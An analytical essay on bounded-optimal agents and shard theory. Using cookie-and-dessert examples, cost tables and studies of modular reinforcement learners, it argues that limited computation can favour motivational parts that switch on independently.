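*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) replaces the ideal of always taking the best action with a standard that a real machine can meet. For a machine *M* and a range of environments *E*, let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l*, including the effects of any delay while it calculates. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest value among all the programs *L<sub>M</sub>* that the machine can run:

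*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

An idealised agent follows the best of all policies, including those that no program could carry out in time. In chess, a computer could in principle search every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time long before it moved. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which one it is. AIXItl also limits the running time of its programs, but it chooses among them again at every step, whereas a designer chooses a bounded-optimal program once, before the agent starts.

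The best program can consist of a single decision procedure. Russell and Subramanian studied simple programs that run a series of decision procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality, and then act on the best recommendation they have. If the agent knows its deadline, the best program contains only the best procedure that finishes in time. One procedure is also enough if each second of thought reduces utility by the same fixed amount.

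An uncertain deadline can change this. Suppose a waiter will arrive at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and a diner who hasn't decided by then gets nothing. A quick habit takes one second and leads to a meal worth 0.5 on average, while careful thought takes five seconds and leads to one worth 0.9. Either procedure alone has an expected value of 0.45. Running the habit first and then thinking carefully raises the expected value to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61, because the diner already has an answer if the waiter comes early.

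Russell and Subramanian found a smaller gain in a simulated mail sorter that could use 40 neural networks of different speeds to read postcodes. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. Separate parts help these programs perform better, but they are not separate motivations, because they all serve the same goal, as the diner's habit and careful thought do.

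### Udell's factored utility functions

David Udell describes shards as "factored utility functions", which divide a utility function into parts that the agent can store and use separately. In his view, a person's utility function contains far too much information for the brain to represent as a whole, so the brain instead has computations that activate when the person notices a relevant opportunity. On this view, shard theory is a version of the standard theory of agents for minds with limited computation.

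Dividing a utility function into parts can save a lot of memory. An agent that cares about 30 goods, each of which it either has or lacks, would need more than a billion entries to list the utility of every combination. If its utility function is additive, it needs only 30 numbers. If pairs of goods also interact, it needs another 435.

The agent could store the terms separately and still add up all 30 at every decision, without switching any off. Udell's claim therefore also depends on the saving in computation that Kwa listed as his third difference between shards and utility maximisers.

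### When a switch pays for itself

Suppose the dessert agent's cookie term changes the best action in 2 per cent of situations, and the agent loses 3 units of utility each time it ignores the term in one of them. Evaluating the term reduces utility by 0.1 units. A cue, such as the sight of a bakery, identifies exactly those situations, and checking for it reduces utility by 0.01 units.

| Program | Computation per step | Average loss from wrong actions | Total cost |
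|---|---|---|---|
| Never evaluate the cookie term | 0 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Always evaluate it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Evaluate it only when the cue appears | 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best of these three programs switches the cookie term on and off, in the sense that it evaluates the term only in some contexts. The utility function we use to compare the programs stays the same throughout. The example doesn't prove that this program is bounded-optimal for any real machine, because that would require comparing it with every other program the machine could run.

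With the other figures fixed, the cue program is best when the penalty for evaluating the term is between about 0.0102 and 2.5. Below that range, checking for the cue adds more penalty than it avoids. Above it, the agent does better by ignoring cookies altogether.

Limited computation also gives a less arbitrary threshold for calling a far-sighted agent's cookie term "on". Such an agent has reason to evaluate the term only where ignoring it would lose more utility than evaluating it would. At the stall with two exits, the routes to the bakery took 60 and 70 minutes, and choosing at random would lose about 0.13 on average. This is slightly more than the 0.1 lost by evaluating the term, so the evaluation is worthwhile. If the longer route took 65 minutes, the average loss from choosing at random would be about 0.07, and the agent should ignore cookies.

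### Cues that make mistakes

Real cues are less reliable. Let *h* be the share of important situations in which the cue appears, and let *f* be the share of other situations in which it appears by mistake. The total cost per step is

0.01 + 0.1 × (0.02*h* + 0.98*f*) + 0.06 × (1 − *h*).

The middle term is the penalty for evaluating cookies whenever the cue appears, and the last term is the loss when the agent misses an important situation.

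| Important situations with the cue | Other situations with the cue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.012 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.041 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.061 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.065 |

The last two cues are worse than never evaluating the term, which gives a loss of 0.06. A cue that appears only in important situations is worth checking if it appears in more than about 17 per cent of them. A cue that appears in all the important situations is worth checking if it appears in fewer than about 49 per cent of the other situations.

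A perfect cue may also make the agent's parts less independent. In the café that allows one dessert per customer, the cookie term changes the choice only if ice cream is unlikely enough, so a perfect cue for cookies would have to depend on how likely ice cream is. The smell of baking is a simpler cue that doesn't depend on ice cream. It would sometimes switch the cookie term on when the term doesn't change the choice, but it would leave the two terms more independent.

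Limited computation can also favour a single switch for several terms. Suppose the agent has a second term, for phoning its parents, with the same computational requirements and its own 2 per cent of situations, which occur independently of the first. Two perfect cues require 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. One cue that appears in either kind of situation and switches on both terms requires about 0.01 + 0.0396 × 0.2 = 0.018, if checking for it takes no more computation than checking for one of the others. The shared switch requires less computation, but it never turns on one term without the other, so it doesn't meet Turner's condition. If checking each cue took only 0.001, separate switches would be better, at 0.006 against about 0.009. Limited computation can therefore favour separate motivations in Turner's sense, but only when checking separate cues takes little enough computation.

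An agent made of shards might not have the right switches, even when separate switches would be best. Udell describes shards that form coalitions and gain control by preventing other shards from activating, and he acknowledges that the results can be arbitrarily good or bad. If the cookie shard kept the parents shard inactive when a phone call mattered, the agent would lose 3 units. Calling shards factored utility functions explains why an agent might benefit from having them, but not why reinforcement would produce a good set.

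### The price of information

In the cookie example, we simply assumed a price for each calculation. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive a price from how much deliberation changes the agent's behaviour. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the agent would choose option *x* before deliberating and *P*(*x*) the probability afterwards. The agent's best *P* is the one that maximises

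Σ *P*(*x*) *U*(*x*) − (1/α) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Todorov used as the penalty for changing an agent's random movements. The number α converts between information and utility, and a higher α means a smaller utility penalty per unit of information.

The logarithm comes from a model of search in which the agent draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one. If a share *p* of the options is acceptable, this takes 1/*p* draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the penalty for searching to depend continuously on *p* and to fall as *p* rises. They also require the total penalty to be the same whether the agent narrows the options in one stage or two. For example, finding one option among 100 must carry the same penalty as narrowing 100 to 10 and then 10 to 1. Only a penalty of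 −(1/α) log *p* meets these requirements.

The best *P*(*x*) is proportional to *Q*(*x*) exp(α*U*(*x*)). If the dessert agent starts out equally likely to choose ice cream, worth 10, or a cookie, worth 5, it should choose ice cream 73 per cent of the time when α is 0.2 and 99 per cent of the time when α is 1. As α approaches zero, the agent's choice probabilities approach its starting probabilities, *Q*(*x*), and as α grows without limit, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

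Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent would face an infinite regress if, before each decision, it weighed the benefits of thinking against the computation required. That weighing is a second optimisation problem, which also takes computation, so the agent would have to weigh whether solving it was worthwhile, and so on. The cookie program avoids this regress because a designer or a training process has already settled whether its cue is worth checking.

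### Why limits can produce specialists

*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) applies this trade-off to an agent that faces many situations. If the agent has the best possible starting habits, the average amount of information it must process depends on how much its actions reveal about the situation it is in. This amount is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest for one that responds differently to every situation.

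Their example is a shop's recommendation system that sees which of 13 items a customer has bought. The best recommendation for that item is worth 3, the best-seller in its category 2.2, and the best-seller in its broader department 1.6. If all purchases are equally likely, the system needs about 3.7 bits to identify the item, 2.0 for the category and 1.0 for the department. We can then compare four simple policies as we vary how much value we subtract for each bit used.

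| Policy | Price 0.2 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.7 | Price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the item | **2.26** | 1.15 | 0.41 | −0.70 |
| Respond to the category | 1.80 | **1.21** | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Respond to the department | 1.40 | 1.10 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| Always recommend the same thing | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | **0.86** |

When an agent can process less information, the best of these policies treats more situations alike. Genewein and colleagues call this abstraction, and they derive hierarchies of decision-makers by applying the same principle to systems with several processing stages. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019) similarly argue that decision-makers specialise because their resources are limited.

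The shop shows why a division of labour can help. Suppose no component can process more than 3 bits per decision. A single component can't distinguish all 13 items, because that takes 3.7 bits. But one component can use 1 bit to identify the department and pass the purchase to a specialist for that department. The food specialist must distinguish seven items, which takes 2.8 bits, and the electronics specialist six, which takes 2.6.

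However, these specialists are divided by situation rather than by want. Both serve the shop's sales, and only one handles each purchase, so they cannot both be on at once. This kind of argument would support separate motivations only if it gave a reason to divide the agent by need.

### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested such a division in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource rose when it was near a supply and otherwise fell slowly. All four levels started at 0.5, and the agent had to raise them to 5 and keep them there over a single life of 30,000 steps.

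One version of the agent was a single neural network rewarded for reducing Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for correcting its own level. As in Q-decomposition, this second version added the four networks' values for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters and used the discount factor that worked best for the single network.

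Reinforcement learners usually need to take random actions at first to discover what works. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network improved as the phase grew longer. With 1 step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks did with any number of steps. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others, so when the agent crosses the grid because of thirst, the food network learns about places it would not have led the agent to visit.

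In a second test, one of the four levels was fixed at 20 halfway through the agent's life. Over 50 runs, the single network's control of the other three levels got worse and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

This second result may come more from the rewards than from the modules. The single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. With one level stuck 15 units too high, correcting a deviation of 1 in another level lowers the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. In the modular agent, the network for the corrected level gets a reward of 1, because its drive depends only on that level. A fairer test would give a single network the sum of the four separate rewards. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from having separate networks.

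Russell and Zimdars found that separate Q-learners can choose badly because each one's value estimates assume that it will choose all later actions. The modular agent's success is compatible with this finding, because Russell and Zimdars compared policies with the true optimum, while Dulberg and colleagues compared two learners with limited experience. The discount factor of 0.5 also gave distant rewards little weight for both learners, which limits the harm from overestimating those rewards.

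*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to various environments and larger numbers of needs. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better with change, and they still regulated themselves well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The paper attributes their robustness partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representation.

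Modules can also help when they don't correspond to needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular agents formed more accurate beliefs than undivided ones about tasks they had not been trained on. Even after ten times the original training, the undivided agents still generalised worse. The division concerned beliefs, so an advantage for modular agents is not by itself evidence for separate motivations.

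### A standard outside the agent

A defender of Turner's view could object that every program in these comparisons still serves one utility function. In the cookie example, we added a penalty for computation to the loss from wrong actions and preferred the program with the lowest total. The cookie term served only to keep that total low.

We judged the programs by one utility function, but an agent can solve the problem that function defines without representing it. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as part of the designer's problem. The cookie program needs a cue and a cookie term, but no record of the 0.06, 0.1 and 0.012 that made it the best choice. Similarly, in Ortega and colleagues' model, the agent tries to maximise utility until it runs out of resources, but to an observer it appears to have maximised utility minus a penalty for deliberation.

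As with AIXI, the single function therefore doesn't settle how many motivational circuits the best program has.

Kwa's test would not detect the cookie program's switch if the cue were perfect, just as it did not detect the dessert agent's two circuits. But if the cue misses half the important situations, the agent acts as if cookies were worthless whenever the cue is absent. Someone could exploit this inconsistency, but the program may still be the best available if preventing the losses would take more computation than it is worth.

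So for people and trained networks, which have limited computation, the answer is a qualified yes. The best program for one utility function can include parts that switch on and off independently. But this answer redefines "optimal" to mean the best program under a computation limit, and Turner's example was AIXI, which has no such limit. With unlimited computation, a program that always evaluates every term loses nothing, and no cue can improve on it. A program that used a perfect cue to switch terms on and off would do equally well. Unlimited computation therefore removes this reason for an agent to have switches, but it doesn't rule them out.
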